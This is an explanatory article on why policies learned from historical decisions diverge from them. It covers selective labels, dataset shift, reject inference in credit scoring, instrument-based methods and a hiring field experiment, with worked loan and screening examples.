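# Why a learned policy can diverge from the historical cases that trained it, and how to test for it

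## What does it mean for a learned policy to diverge from its training cases?

A learned policy is a rule, fitted to data, that maps the recorded features of a case to a recommendation or an action. Banks use such rules to screen loan applications, courts to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and hospitals to decide which patients need a test. Robots that learn from human demonstrations and language models trained on rated answers also use learned policies. Developers train all of these policies on historical cases, which are records of what someone knew, what they decided and, if it was observed, what happened afterwards.

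A learned policy diverges from its training cases when its recommendations differ systematically from what those cases show or were meant to teach. This happens often. For example, a policy may approve applicants whom loan officers used to refuse, or work well in one hospital and badly in the next. Divergence has several causes: past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded, training favours whatever scored well on those records, and new cases are rarely quite like the old ones.

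### Features, decision, outcome

A lender's file on one application has three parts. X is the set of features on record when the application came in, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. D is the decision, 1 if the lender granted the loan and 0 if it refused. Y is the outcome, 1 for a default and 0 for full repayment. The lender learns Y only where D = 1, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. This gap is usually called selective labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes the same gap in hiring and medicine, where an employer sees performance only for the people it hired and a hospital sees results only for the patients it tested.

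### Copying, predicting and choosing

Developers can train a policy on such files with three different aims, all of which are often called "learning from past cases". The policy can copy the past decision by estimating D from X, predict the outcome by estimating Y from X, or choose the action with the highest estimated reward, once the developer has put a value on each outcome. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes choosing from predicting by two additions, an action the system controls and a reward that scores it.

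A hypothetical loan application shows how much the aims can differ. The applicant asks for £1,000, and the lender can refuse, lend the full amount or offer £500. Of the last 1,000 applicants with files like hers, examiners refused 700, lent £1,000 to 200 (of whom 40 defaulted) and lent £500 to 100 (of whom 10 defaulted).

- A policy trained to copy recommends refusal, since that is what examiners usually did.
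- A policy trained to predict default on the requested loan puts the risk at 20%. If the lender approves anyone below 25%, she gets £1,000.
- A policy trained on reward compares profits. Say a repaid £1,000 loan earns £200 and a default loses £700. The expected profit is 0.8 × £200 − 0.2 × £700 = £20. For the £500 loan, with half the gain and half the loss, it is 0.9 × £100 − 0.1 × £350 = £55. The policy offers £500.

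The arithmetic is correct. The lender needed a cut-off to turn the prediction into a recommendation, and a different cut-off would have reversed the answer. The reward calculation requires the strongest assumption, that she would behave like the people who received £500. Examiners may have reserved small loans for applicants who seemed careful, in which case the 10% default rate reflects those applicants rather than the size of the loan. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) treats this as the general difficulty with choosing from records, which contain the results of the decisions managers made but not of the alternatives.

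Copying has a long history in lending. *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System* (Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe, 1995) describes a program that GE's mortgage-insurance business built partly from example decisions by its own experts. In its first month, practising underwriters agreed with 98% of its recommendations to approve. The developers had considered statistical scoring, which estimates the probability of default from borrowers' histories. They listed among its drawbacks that it handled mitigating circumstances poorly and gave a number without reasons. Agreement of 98% is a good result for a copy, but it would have been just as high if the underwriters had misjudged the risk of default, because it does not depend on Y.

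A model that copies past decisions can do badly when judged by outcomes. In an experiment in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020), a model trained on past screening decisions predicted a later outcome significantly worse than models trained on that outcome, even though the first model had access to more of the relevant factors.

The aims can also conflict inside one firm. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a high-cost British lender that assigned first-time applicants to loan examiners by blind rotation, so that strict and lenient examiners faced similar people. The firm judged its examiners on short-run default, although its own interest was long-run profit. The second most lenient fifth of examiners refused 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient fifth. Their default rate was 2.3 points lower,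 but their profit per applicant was also £29 lower. With the same number of extra refusals, a rule that predicted default would have cut the default rate by 4.8 points, and a rule that predicted long-run profit would have raised profit by £38 per applicant. The mismatch hurt immigrant and older applicants most, because they were more likely to default early than other applicants who were equally profitable in the long run. A policy trained to copy these examiners would have reproduced their aversion to early default, even if the firm wanted it to maximize long-run profit.

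### What counts as divergence

A policy may disagree with past decisions on the cases that trained it. A reviewer can measure this by running the policy on those cases and counting the mismatches with D.

The policy may also behave differently on a new kind of case, even if its formula hasn't changed. If a lender trains its policy on debt-consolidation loans and then uses it for credit-card borrowers, the mix of recommendations will change because the applicants differ. Some recommendations may also be worse, because a factor that mattered in one group matters less in the other.

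A policy can also diverge from its training cases over time, even when it is applied to the same type of loan. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on loans that the American online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and applied them to its 2016 loans. The share of loans in default was 15.6% for 2013 and 23.3% for 2016. The models ranked borrowers by risk about as well as before, though not very well in either year, but their predicted probabilities of default were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average.

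None of these divergences is an error by definition. A lender should want its policy to disagree with past decisions if its examiners were pursuing the wrong target. Different behaviour on a new group is correct if the group really is riskier. A policy can also be wrong because it stays the same over time, as when the LendingClub models kept issuing 2013 probabilities after the recorded default share had risen by half. To call a divergence an error, someone has to state the aim and show that the policy served it worse than the alternative would have.

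### How new cases differ from old ones

A policy that is exactly right for past cases can be wrong for new ones. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) illustrates this with a shop ordering stock. If running short costs three times as much per unit as having stock left over, the best order is the 75th percentile of demand. A shop that calculates this correctly from last year's sales will still order too little if demand has since gone up.

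To describe such differences, statisticians split the joint distribution of features and outcomes into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

For a lender, P(X) is the mix of applicants, and P(Y | X) is the chance of default for an applicant with a given file.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a lender starts advertising to students and receives younger applicants, who default at the same rate as earlier applicants with the same files.

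*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y | X). For example, a recession makes a borrower with the same income and debts more likely to default than before. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or loan policy as the common example.

*Label shift* is easier to see if we split the joint distribution the other way, as P(Y) P(X | Y). P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, if a rival bank lures away some of the good payers at random, the share of defaulters rises, but the files of defaulters and of repayers look the same as before.

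Papers define these terms slightly differently. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) restates a taxonomy in which a change counts as concept shift only if either P(X) or P(Y) stays the same, whereas *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows for cases in which P(X) changes as well. The broader definition suits lending because a recession changes both who applies and how well they repay.

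Label shift changes P(Y | X) by multiplying every applicant's odds of default by the same factor. Suppose that 40% of future defaulters and 10% of future repayers have a missed payment on file. When 15.6% of borrowers default, Bayes' rule gives a borrower with a missed payment a 43% chance of default. If the overall default rate rises to 23.3%, that chance becomes 55%. The odds grow by a factor of 1.64 for this borrower and for everyone else, so the order of applicants from safest to riskiest does not change. This is close to what Shoeibi and colleagues found. Ranking held up, and one uniform adjustment to the odds removed between 64% and 93% of the error in the probabilities.

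The pattern is consistent with label shift, but Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the data cannot establish the cause. The public LendingClub data omit loans that were still unsettled. A default can come early, while full repayment often takes the whole term, so the data may overstate the default rate among later loans.

Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift also depends on what the record contains. Suppose that among otherwise identical applicants, those in permanent jobs default 10% of the time and those in temporary jobs 30%. If the share in temporary jobs rises from 20% to 50%, the group's default rate rises from 14% to 20%. This is covariate shift for a lender that records job type, but concept shift for one that doesn't, because applicants with the same file now default more often. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional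 Shifts* (2026) makes the corresponding point about cancer patients, whose outlook can change with unrecorded genetic differences even when their records look alike.

### How cases got into the record

How much the old cases can support depends on how past decision-makers chose among them. Under *selection on recorded features*, they used nothing beyond X, apart from chance. Applicants who share a file would then default at the same rate whether or not they got the loan:

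P(Y | X, D = 1) = P(Y | X)

The equation fails under *selection on hidden information*, where decision-makers acted on facts that are relevant to the outcome but missing from the record. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt. Staff may refuse these applicants by hand even when their score is good. Information can also become hidden later, for instance when a privacy rule stops lenders from using a feature that an older scorecard relied on.

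Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, but ten of them have a court judgment against them that the file doesn't show. Those ten have a 60% chance of default, and the other 90 have a 10% chance. If staff refuse the ten, the records will show a default rate of 10% for this file, but a policy that approves everyone with the file will have a default rate of 15%.

Data on granted loans alone, however much there is, cannot distinguish the two kinds of selection, because they differ in the values of Y that nobody observed. Ulichney and Coston therefore classify selection on recorded features as an assumption that the data cannot directly test. Dobbie and colleagues calculate that lending by predicted long-run profit would earn the British firm £55 more per applicant, a gain of 21%, but they had to assume selection on recorded features to estimate the profits from people who never took a loan.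 Their comparison of strict and lenient examiners is better supported, because it uses loans that the lenient examiners actually made.

A separate condition, *overlap*, requires that every kind of case the policy will face had some chance of appearing in the data with its outcome. A lender that refused everyone with a credit score below 600 has no outcomes for those applicants, even if it faithfully recorded its reasons. In a lending example built on real credit scores, *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) shows that policies learned from data gathered under very strict approval thresholds were useless by the lender's own measure of gain.

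Reweighting does not help where there are no old cases, because there is nothing to weight. This standard remedy for covariate shift, which *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) sets out for credit models, weights each old case by its frequency among new cases divided by its frequency among old ones. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) prove that outside the range of the old data, the old P(Y | X) is arbitrary, so the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value there. They propose comparing each new case with nearby old ones instead, but this describes the neighbours' outcomes and does not show what the old P(Y | X) would have been for the new case.

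### Why a random held-out test misses shared faults

The usual way to check a learned policy is to train it on a random part of the records and measure its performance on the rest. This can reveal that a policy has memorised its training cases, but it cannot reveal a fault that runs through all the records, because both parts share the same selection, method of recording outcomes and period. With the 100 applicants above, the policy predicts a default rate of 10% and the held-out loans default at 10%, so the test does not reveal the 15%.

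Kozodoi and colleagues measured the gap in a simulation. When they tested a model on held-out loans from previously accepted applicants, the default rate among the people it would approve appeared to be 1.4%. On a representative sample of applicants, it was 21%. The simulated lender selected applicants using only recorded features, so hidden information did not cause the gap. They also had real data from a lender that had approved some loans at random. In that data, the typical error in the default rate estimated from accepted applicants was 3.6 percentage points, which is much smaller but still costly for a lender that has based its prices on the estimate.

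The LendingClub records show the same problem over time. A random split of the 2013 loans has a default share of 15.6% on both sides, so it does not reveal the 23.3% share recorded for 2016. Dobbie and colleagues likewise checked for hidden information by confirming that profits predicted from one part of their sample matched profits in another part. The firm observed profits only on loans it had made, so that check covers only borrowers and cannot show how refused applicants would have done.

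A tester who wants to expose a shared fault needs cases collected in another way, such as loans granted at random, loans from a later year or loans from a different lender. The choice of test also affects which policy a lender uses. An earlier paper from Kozodoi's group, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), ranked competing models by their performance on accepted loans and again on an unbiased sample. The two rankings were barely related, and the model that performed best on accepted loans was not the best for actual applicants.

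## What goes wrong when outcomes are known only for selected cases?

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants with identical files, half have a reassuring sign that only the loan officer sees. Of these 500, 10% would default if given a loan, compared with 40% of the other 500. The officer approves 450 people from the first group and 100 from the second.

| | Applicants | Would default | Approved | Approved and defaulted |
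|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring sign | 500 | 50 | 450 | 45 |
| No sign | 500 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 550 | 85 |

The lender's records show 85 defaults on 550 loans, or 15.5%, but the true rate for this file is 25%. If the lender trains a policy on the records and approves everyone with a predicted default rate below 20%, it will approve all 1,000 applicants. As before, a repaid loan earns £200 and a default loses £700. The officer's 550 loans made £33,500, and the policy's 1,000 loans will lose £25,000.

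The policy's estimate is correct for the loans it learned from. The mistake is to learn P(Y | X, D = 1), the default rate among approved applicants, and use it as P(Y | X), the default rate among all applicants. The two are related as follows:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, D = 1) P(D = 1 | X) + P(Y | X, D = 0) P(D = 0 | X)

25% = 15.5% × 0.55 + 36.7% × 0.45

The lender can work out every number on the right except 36.7%, the default rate that the refused applicants would have had.

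The error grows with the officer's skill. Records from an officer who approved people at random would show the correct default rate of 25%, while records from one who approved only people with the reassuring sign would show 10%.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) described this difficulty for bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. They were mainly concerned with evaluation, and they proposed contraction, a method that uses differences in leniency between judges. The problem is still current. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system usually come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

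### If everything the officer knew is on file

If the reassuring sign had been recorded, the lender would have two kinds of file, one with 45 defaults on 450 loans (10%) and the other with 40 defaults on 100 loans (40%). Both rates would be right, although the second is based on fewer loans. Statisticians call such outcomes *missing at random*, meaning that selection depended only on recorded features. When selection also depended on hidden information, the outcomes are *missing not at random*.

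Even when outcomes are missing at random, a model can go wrong if it has to extrapolate. In a simulation where the scorecard used all the relevant features, Kozodoi and colleagues compared a model trained on accepted loans with one trained on everyone's outcomes. The first model approved applicants whose default rate was about 6 percentage points higher. The difference was larger when the simulated lender accepted fewer people.

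Lenders can have very few known outcomes for some groups. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. Weighting the accepted applicants to represent all applicants would have meant counting one of them as 307 people. With those weights, the 4,000 accepted loans would provide about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

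In other settings, some groups have no labels at all. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that we should expect this, because the people who decide which cases get labels are trying to predict the label, so the cases they find easiest to reject never receive one. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Standard corrections for sample selection weight each labelled case by 1/P(D = 1 | X), the inverse of the probability that a case with features X is labelled. They fail here for lack of overlap, meaning that the group has no labelled cases to weight. A model will still produce a risk estimate for these defendants, but only by extrapolating from other defendants.

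This objection applies even if the record is complete. How much it matters depends on what the policy is for. If murder defendants will remain ineligible, the court doesn't need a prediction for them. But a policy meant to reconsider people whom everyone used to reject requires their outcomes.

### Reject inference

Credit scorers have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. Four common methods would treat the 450 refused applicants in the example as follows.

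| Method | Treatment of the 450 | Estimated default rate for the file |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Count each approved applicant as 1.8 people | 15.5% |
| Fuzzy augmentation | Add each refused applicant as 15.5% defaulter and 84.5% repayer | 15.5% |
| Extrapolation with a 20% cut-off | Label all 450 as repayers, since 15.5% is below the cut-off | 8.5% |
| Parcelling | Assume that refused applicants default twice as often | 22.4% |

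Only parcelling moves the estimate towards 25%, because the analyst assumed that refused applicants were riskier. Assuming 2.4 times the risk would have given almost exactly the right answer, but the records give no basis for choosing that number. Extrapolation makes matters worse by turning a prediction that was already too low into invented repayments.

Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) object in *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* that most of these methods are purely empirical. Ehrhardt's essay *Reject Inference* makes the hidden assumptions explicit. Ignoring refused applicants is itself a form of reject inference, and it is valid if outcomes are missing at random and the model has the right form. Fuzzy augmentation always returns the model fitted to accepted loans, as in the table.

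When there are many kinds of file, reweighting can change a model by giving more influence to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. But it assumes that accepted and refused applicants with similar acceptance scores repay equally often. David Hand and William Henley argued in the 1990s that this assumption fails if the old scorecard used a relevant variable that the new one lacks (recounted in Crook and Banasik, 2002, *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*).

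Crook and Banasik could test reweighting properly because they had a 1997 sample in which a lender had granted credit even to applicants it would normally have refused. They measured how well each model ranked applicants using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random defaulter gets a riskier score than a random repayer. On a sample of everyone who applied, a model trained only on applicants the lender would have accepted scored 0.782. Reweighting lowered this to 0.777. A model trained on everyone's actual outcomes reached only 0.784, so even knowing the refused applicants' outcomes would hardly have improved the ranking.

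The loans granted at random in Kozodoi and colleagues' study allowed a similar test. Of nine corrections, only four did better on average than ignoring refused applicants. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter did worst, with an AUC of 0.668, compared with 0.798 for ignoring them. The group's own method, bias-aware self-learning, did best. It infers labels for selected refused applicants and adds them to the training data. It reached an AUC of 0.817 and cut the default rate among approved applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. The group still concluded that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve scorecards.

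Both tests probably understate the damage that hidden information can do, because neither lender resembles the loan officer with a private sign. Crook and Banasik's lender applied its scorecard without overrides, and almost all the variables available when that scorecard was built were also available for the new model. The lender in Kozodoi and colleagues' data had fully automated approvals. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns practitioners that when outcomes are missing not at random, reject inference relies entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

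Newer methods label refused applicants more selectively. The one in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025), for instance, combines outlier detection with a confidence requirement. This limits extreme extrapolation, but it doesn't solve the problem in the example, where refused and approved applicants look identical on file.

Another approach is to look for a *shadow variable*, a feature that predicts default but had no direct influence on the lender's decision. Suppose people who have lived longer at their address default less, and the lender ignored this. If accepted applicants have lived at their address longer than refused applicants with otherwise identical files, the lender must have been selecting on something else that predicts default. The size of the difference helps to show how strong that selection was.

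Bücker and co-authors tried this in 2013 on the German bank's data, using months at the current address. In the 2026 paper, he finds that this variable was indeed unrelated to acceptance but also nearly unrelated to default, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a usual minimum of 10. None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked, because the only one that predicted default well enough, the credit-bureau score, also affected acceptance. The same search failed in LendingClub's 2014 data, which had 1.8 million applications.

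Bücker proves that this is to be expected when a lender has built the best scorecard it can for predicting default. Such a scorecard uses every feature that helps, so a feature it ignores adds nothing to the prediction, at least in any form the scorecard could use. The proof assumes that the lender and the analyst predict the same outcome from the same features, which is common in credit scoring.

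He also calculated how much hidden selection the scorecard's learned weightings could withstand. Among existing customers, nine weightings were statistically significant when estimated from accepted loans. When he allowed for good risks being up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad risks with the same file, only one weighting, for the lowest credit-bureau class, was still clearly positive or negative. That amount of hidden selection is not extreme, since the officer in the example approved 62% of future repayers and 34% of future defaulters, a ratio of 1.8.

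### Using cases on which experts agree

The decision to refuse a case is itself informative. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova use such decisions to fill the regions without labels. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. If a case's estimated chance of having a label is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they treat the experts' prediction as the outcome and add the case to the training data. They can then reweight the remaining cases in the usual way.

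The method assumes that experts are right when they consistently reject a kind of case, but it does not require them to be consistent in general.

The three researchers tried this approach on records from the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the records contain the outcome only for those referrals. Adding the consistently rejected cases did not change overall performance. There were few of them, and the model trained on investigated referrals already gave them fairly low risk scores.

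They then altered the data so that a large group of referrals was always rejected and never led to a placement. A model trained only on the investigated referrals did badly on this group, and the augmented model did well. This difference did not appear when the models were tested only on investigated referrals. The experiment shows that the method can transfer expert knowledge to a model, but the altered data guaranteed that the experts were right.

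Usually only one expert sees each case. To address this, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in a later paper titled *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate how much each expert's past decisions influence the model's prediction of the human decision. If a confident prediction depends on many experts, they infer that the experts agree. If it depends on one or two, it may only reflect those people's habits.

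Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. If every officer refuses people from a certain postcode because of a false belief about them, the method will record all of them as defaulters, and the policy will learn that false belief. The 2021 paper says that the observed data alone cannot rule this out, unless one assumes that the experts were trying to predict only the recorded outcome. It suggests checking whether the inferred labels differ between demographic groups, but does not consider this check conclusive.

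Expert agreement doesn't help with the 1,000 applicants either, because the officer approved 55% of them, which leaves no consistent decision to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova say more generally that their method neither solves the problem of hidden information nor makes it worse.

### Adding facts from outside the records

If the lender somehow knew that 25% of all applicants with this file would default, it could work out the default rate among those it refused. There would be 250 defaulters in total and 85 among the approved, so 165 of the 450 refused applicants, or 36.7%, would have defaulted.

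Lenders seldom have such a figure, but medicine often does, because public health agencies estimate how common diseases are. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, use this to predict disease in people whom doctors did not test. Their model has three parts:

- Risk score: r = Xβ + Z
- Chance of disease: P(Y = 1) = σ(r)
- Chance of a test: P(D = 1) = σ(αr + Xγ)

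Z is hidden information, such as how ill the patient looks, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The number α measures how closely testing follows risk. The weights γ capture other influences on testing, such as an age-based screening policy.

One version of this model is equivalent to the Heckman model, James Heckman's 1970s correction for selected samples. It describes selection and outcome with two equations whose hidden parts may be correlated. Without further constraints, its estimates depend heavily on the assumed distribution of the hidden information. It can also make results worse where there is little hidden selection. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, it performed poorly when the scorecard made every decision and beat self-learning only when staff overrode more than 20% of decisions.

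Balachandar and colleagues therefore add two constraints. The *prevalence constraint* fixes the overall disease rate at its known value. The *expertise constraint* requires certain features to affect testing only through risk. For example, a woman's height should not affect her chance of a mammogram once her cancer risk is accounted for. They prove that, for the Heckman version, fixing any one parameter in this way does not make the estimates of the others less precise on average.

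The researchers tested the model on 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. They set the overall breast cancer rate at 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among untested women.

Without the constraint, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose and then fell as women approached 45, which contradicts the medical evidence. Routine screening in the UK starts at 50, so younger women who get tested tend to be at unusually high risk. Adding the constraint removed the false decline.

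Checking predictions for untested women is harder, but some returned for a later visit. Among those who did, the cancer rate was 4.1% in the fifth with the highest predicted risk and 1.6% in the fifth with the lowest. The model's inferences about hidden information also looked plausible, because women with the highest inferred values of Z were twice as likely to have a family history of breast cancer, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the model. The women who returned may not be typical of all untested women. The AUC was also only 0.63, though established breast cancer models do about as well.

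Either constraint can mislead if it is wrong. The estimates for untested people would shift if the disease rate came from a different population, or if a feature affected testing for reasons unrelated to risk and the model assumed it didn't.

### Comparing several decision-makers

Suppose a second, more lenient officer receives another 1,000 applicants with the same file. The lender assigns applicants at random, so half of this group also have the reassuring sign. The lenient officer approves 490 applicants with the sign and 260 without it. Of these 750 borrowers, 153 default. That is 200 more loans and 68 more defaults than under the strict officer. The extra loans give the lender evidence about people the strict officer would have refused.

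*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses the assigned officer, Z, as an *instrument*, a variable that affects who gets a loan but is unrelated to who would repay. (Z no longer stands for hidden information.) This requires that officers differ in their decisions, that their assignment is unrelated to applicants' hidden features, and that the officer's identity affects the recorded outcome only through the decision to lend.

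Under one further assumption, the lender can calculate the default rate for all applicants with a given file:

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

With two officers, this is the number of extra defaults divided by the number of extra loans. Here it gives 68/200, or 34%, which is too high because the lenient officer's extra loans went mostly to people without the reassuring sign. If they had gone equally to both groups, say 40 to each, there would have been 20 extra defaults on 80 extra loans, and the formula would have given 25%.

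The further assumption rules out this kind of imbalance. Roughly, it requires that hidden information predicting default does not also predict how much the officers disagree. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. Lenient officers, for example, probably differ from strict ones mainly in how they treat doubtful applicants.

Without the assumption, the data give only a range for the default rate. The lenient officer's loans put it between 15.3%, if all 250 refused applicants would have repaid, and 40.3%, if all of them would have defaulted. The same calculation for the strict officer gives 8.5% to 53.5%. Because the two officers saw similar applicants, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so the lenient officer's narrower range applies.

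Chen and colleagues train a classifier to minimize the error rate in the worst case that the range allows. It would predict repayment for this file, since the default rate is below 50% across the whole range. A lender with a 20% cut-off still needs a narrower range or a rule for deciding under uncertainty.

One study tested its new methods on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. It simulated ten loan officers, assigned each loan to one at random, and hid the outcomes of the loans they refused. The more the officers relied on information missing from the data, the more the new methods improved on training with only the remaining outcomes. Ordinary reweighting helped little. The method based on ranges did better than the exact formula even when the formula's assumptions held, perhaps because the formula requires dividing one noisy estimate by another.

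The simulation assigned cases at random, but real organisations may not. The British lender came close by rotating applicants blindly between examiners. A hotline may not assign calls randomly, because workers on night or weekend shifts can receive different kinds of calls, as De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues note. A comparison between workers would then partly reflect differences between the families they assessed.

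## Why can a system trained on people's decisions decide differently from those people?

Two loan officers may disagree about the same file, and the same officer may approve it on Monday and refuse it on Friday. Decision noise is variation like this, unrelated to the merits of the case. A fitted policy normally has none, because it always gives the same answer to the same features.

In the first example, examiners had refused 70% of applicants with a certain file. A policy trained to copy them turns that tendency into a fixed choice and refuses everyone with that file.

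The policy follows the officers' usual decision, so it removes their occasional mistakes if they were usually right, but also their occasional correct decisions if they were usually wrong.

### A model of biased and inconsistent screeners

Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, works this out for hiring. In a simple version of the model, a screener can interview only one of two candidates. The better type would pass the interview with probability p1, and the worse type with a lower probability, p0. The screener earns a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, but also gets a private satisfaction b from choosing the worse type, which represents prejudice. A random shock η, perhaps from the weather or a football result, makes the better type more or less appealing on the day. The screener picks the better type if

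r·p1 + η > r·p0 + b

The probability of this is q. Stronger prejudice lowers q, and a larger reward or a wider gap in quality raises it. If prejudice would otherwise determine the decision, more noise also raises q, up to a limit of one half.

An engineer then trains an algorithm on records of each candidate's type and whether the candidate received an offer. Candidates who never got an interview count as failures, just like those who had one and failed. The recorded success rate is therefore q·p1 for the better type and (1 − q)·p0 for the worse type. The algorithm always picks the type with the higher recorded rate, so it picks the better type if

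q·p1 > (1 − q)·p0, which is the same as q > p0 / (p0 + p1)

With p1 = 0.6 and p0 = 0.4, the switch comes at q = 0.4.

| Screeners pick the better type (q) | Recorded success, better type | Recorded success, worse type | Algorithm always picks | Pass rate, screeners | Pass rate, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40% | Worse type | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 18% | 28% | Worse type | 46% | 40% |
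| 45% | 27% | 22% | Better type | 49% | 60% |
| 80% | 48% | 8% | Better type | 56% | 60% |

In the first row, the screeners are biased and perfectly consistent, so the algorithm copies them exactly. At 30%, the screeners are inconsistent enough to interview the better type three times in ten. The algorithm removes those exceptions and so does worse than they did. At 45%, the screeners still favour the worse type, but they make enough exceptions that the better type's results show up in the records, and the algorithm reverses their preference. In the last row, the screeners usually choose correctly, and the algorithm does better than they do by removing their lapses.

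Noise helps here because it works as an accidental experiment, though an inefficient one. A firm can also explore deliberately, as Li, Raymond and Bergman propose in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020).

The algorithm needs fewer exceptions when the gap in quality is wider. The switch would come at q = 0.2 if the two types passed 80% and 20% of the time, but at q = 0.48 if they passed 52% and 48% of the time. For a given q, the biases that harm an employer most are therefore the easiest to correct. Strong prejudice is still hard to correct because it lowers q, so more noise is needed to overcome it.

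The threshold also depends on counting people who were never interviewed as failures. If the engineer used only interviewed candidates and the shocks were random, the records would show pass rates of 60% and 40% at any q above zero, given enough interviews. The algorithm would then pick the better type even at q = 0.3. At q = 0, the better type would have no interview results, which is the lack of overlap described earlier. Cowgill assumes the cruder label because it needs only data that firms commonly have, and treats the results as a lower bound on what an algorithm could achieve.

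With that label, some bias remains even when the algorithm picks correctly. At q = 0.45, the better type looks 23% more likely to succeed than the worse type, when the true figure is 50%. This error doesn't affect a choice between two candidates who differ only in type. In a larger pool, where other qualities also count, the algorithm could still rank the better type too low. The records give the correct ratio only if screeners pick at random.

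Noise in selection can't correct for bias in the interviews either. If interviewers failed more than a third of the candidates of the better type who deserved to pass, the algorithm would favour the worse type even if the screeners had picked candidates at random.

### Why a good fit can be a bad sign

In the first three rows of the table, the algorithm's choice matches the screener's in 100%, 70% and 45% of cases. The algorithm that matches in 70% of cases lowers the pass rate by 6 percentage points, and the one that matches in 45% raises it by 11. A firm that chose between these two by their fit to past decisions would pick the one that lowers the pass rate.

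More data from the same screeners would not expose the problem, because the new records would contain the same bias. Disagreeing with the screeners doesn't prove that an algorithm is good, since a useless one would also disagree with them. The firm needs to compare how many of the algorithm's candidates pass with how many of the screeners' candidates do.

The model also gives reason to doubt that expert decisions make good training data. Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than other people but can be more biased in favour of their own field. If so, an algorithm may learn less from experts, because they seldom try the alternative. This is in tension with the method of De-Arteaga and colleagues, which relies on experts' consistent rejections.

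### A field experiment in hiring

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from a four-year period. Its features covered education, work history, listed skills and the wording of the résumé. As in the model, the label was whether the candidate received an offer, and the designers did not correct for the screeners' choice of whom to interview.

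About 40,000 people applied during the experiment. The algorithm flagged roughly 800 of them as having at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the other half went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

Under the usual process, about half of the flagged candidates got an interview. Automatic interviews raised this share by about 30 percentage points, and most of those who still weren't interviewed had withdrawn. To find out how the extra candidates performed, Cowgill divided the difference in offers between the two groups by the difference in interviews. This is the same kind of ratio as for strict and lenient loan officers, but here a random draw determined who got the extra interviews.

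Of the candidates whom the algorithm chose and the screeners would have rejected, 37% passed. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted each day. That is a crude measure of a programmer's work, although colleagues reviewed all the code and the company did not reward people for its length.

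The algorithm selected more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of non-elite colleges, and people without a referral or previous experience. The gains came from these less traditional candidates. Interviewers rated the algorithm's candidates about the same as the screeners' on general aptitude, but higher on cultural fit and leadership.

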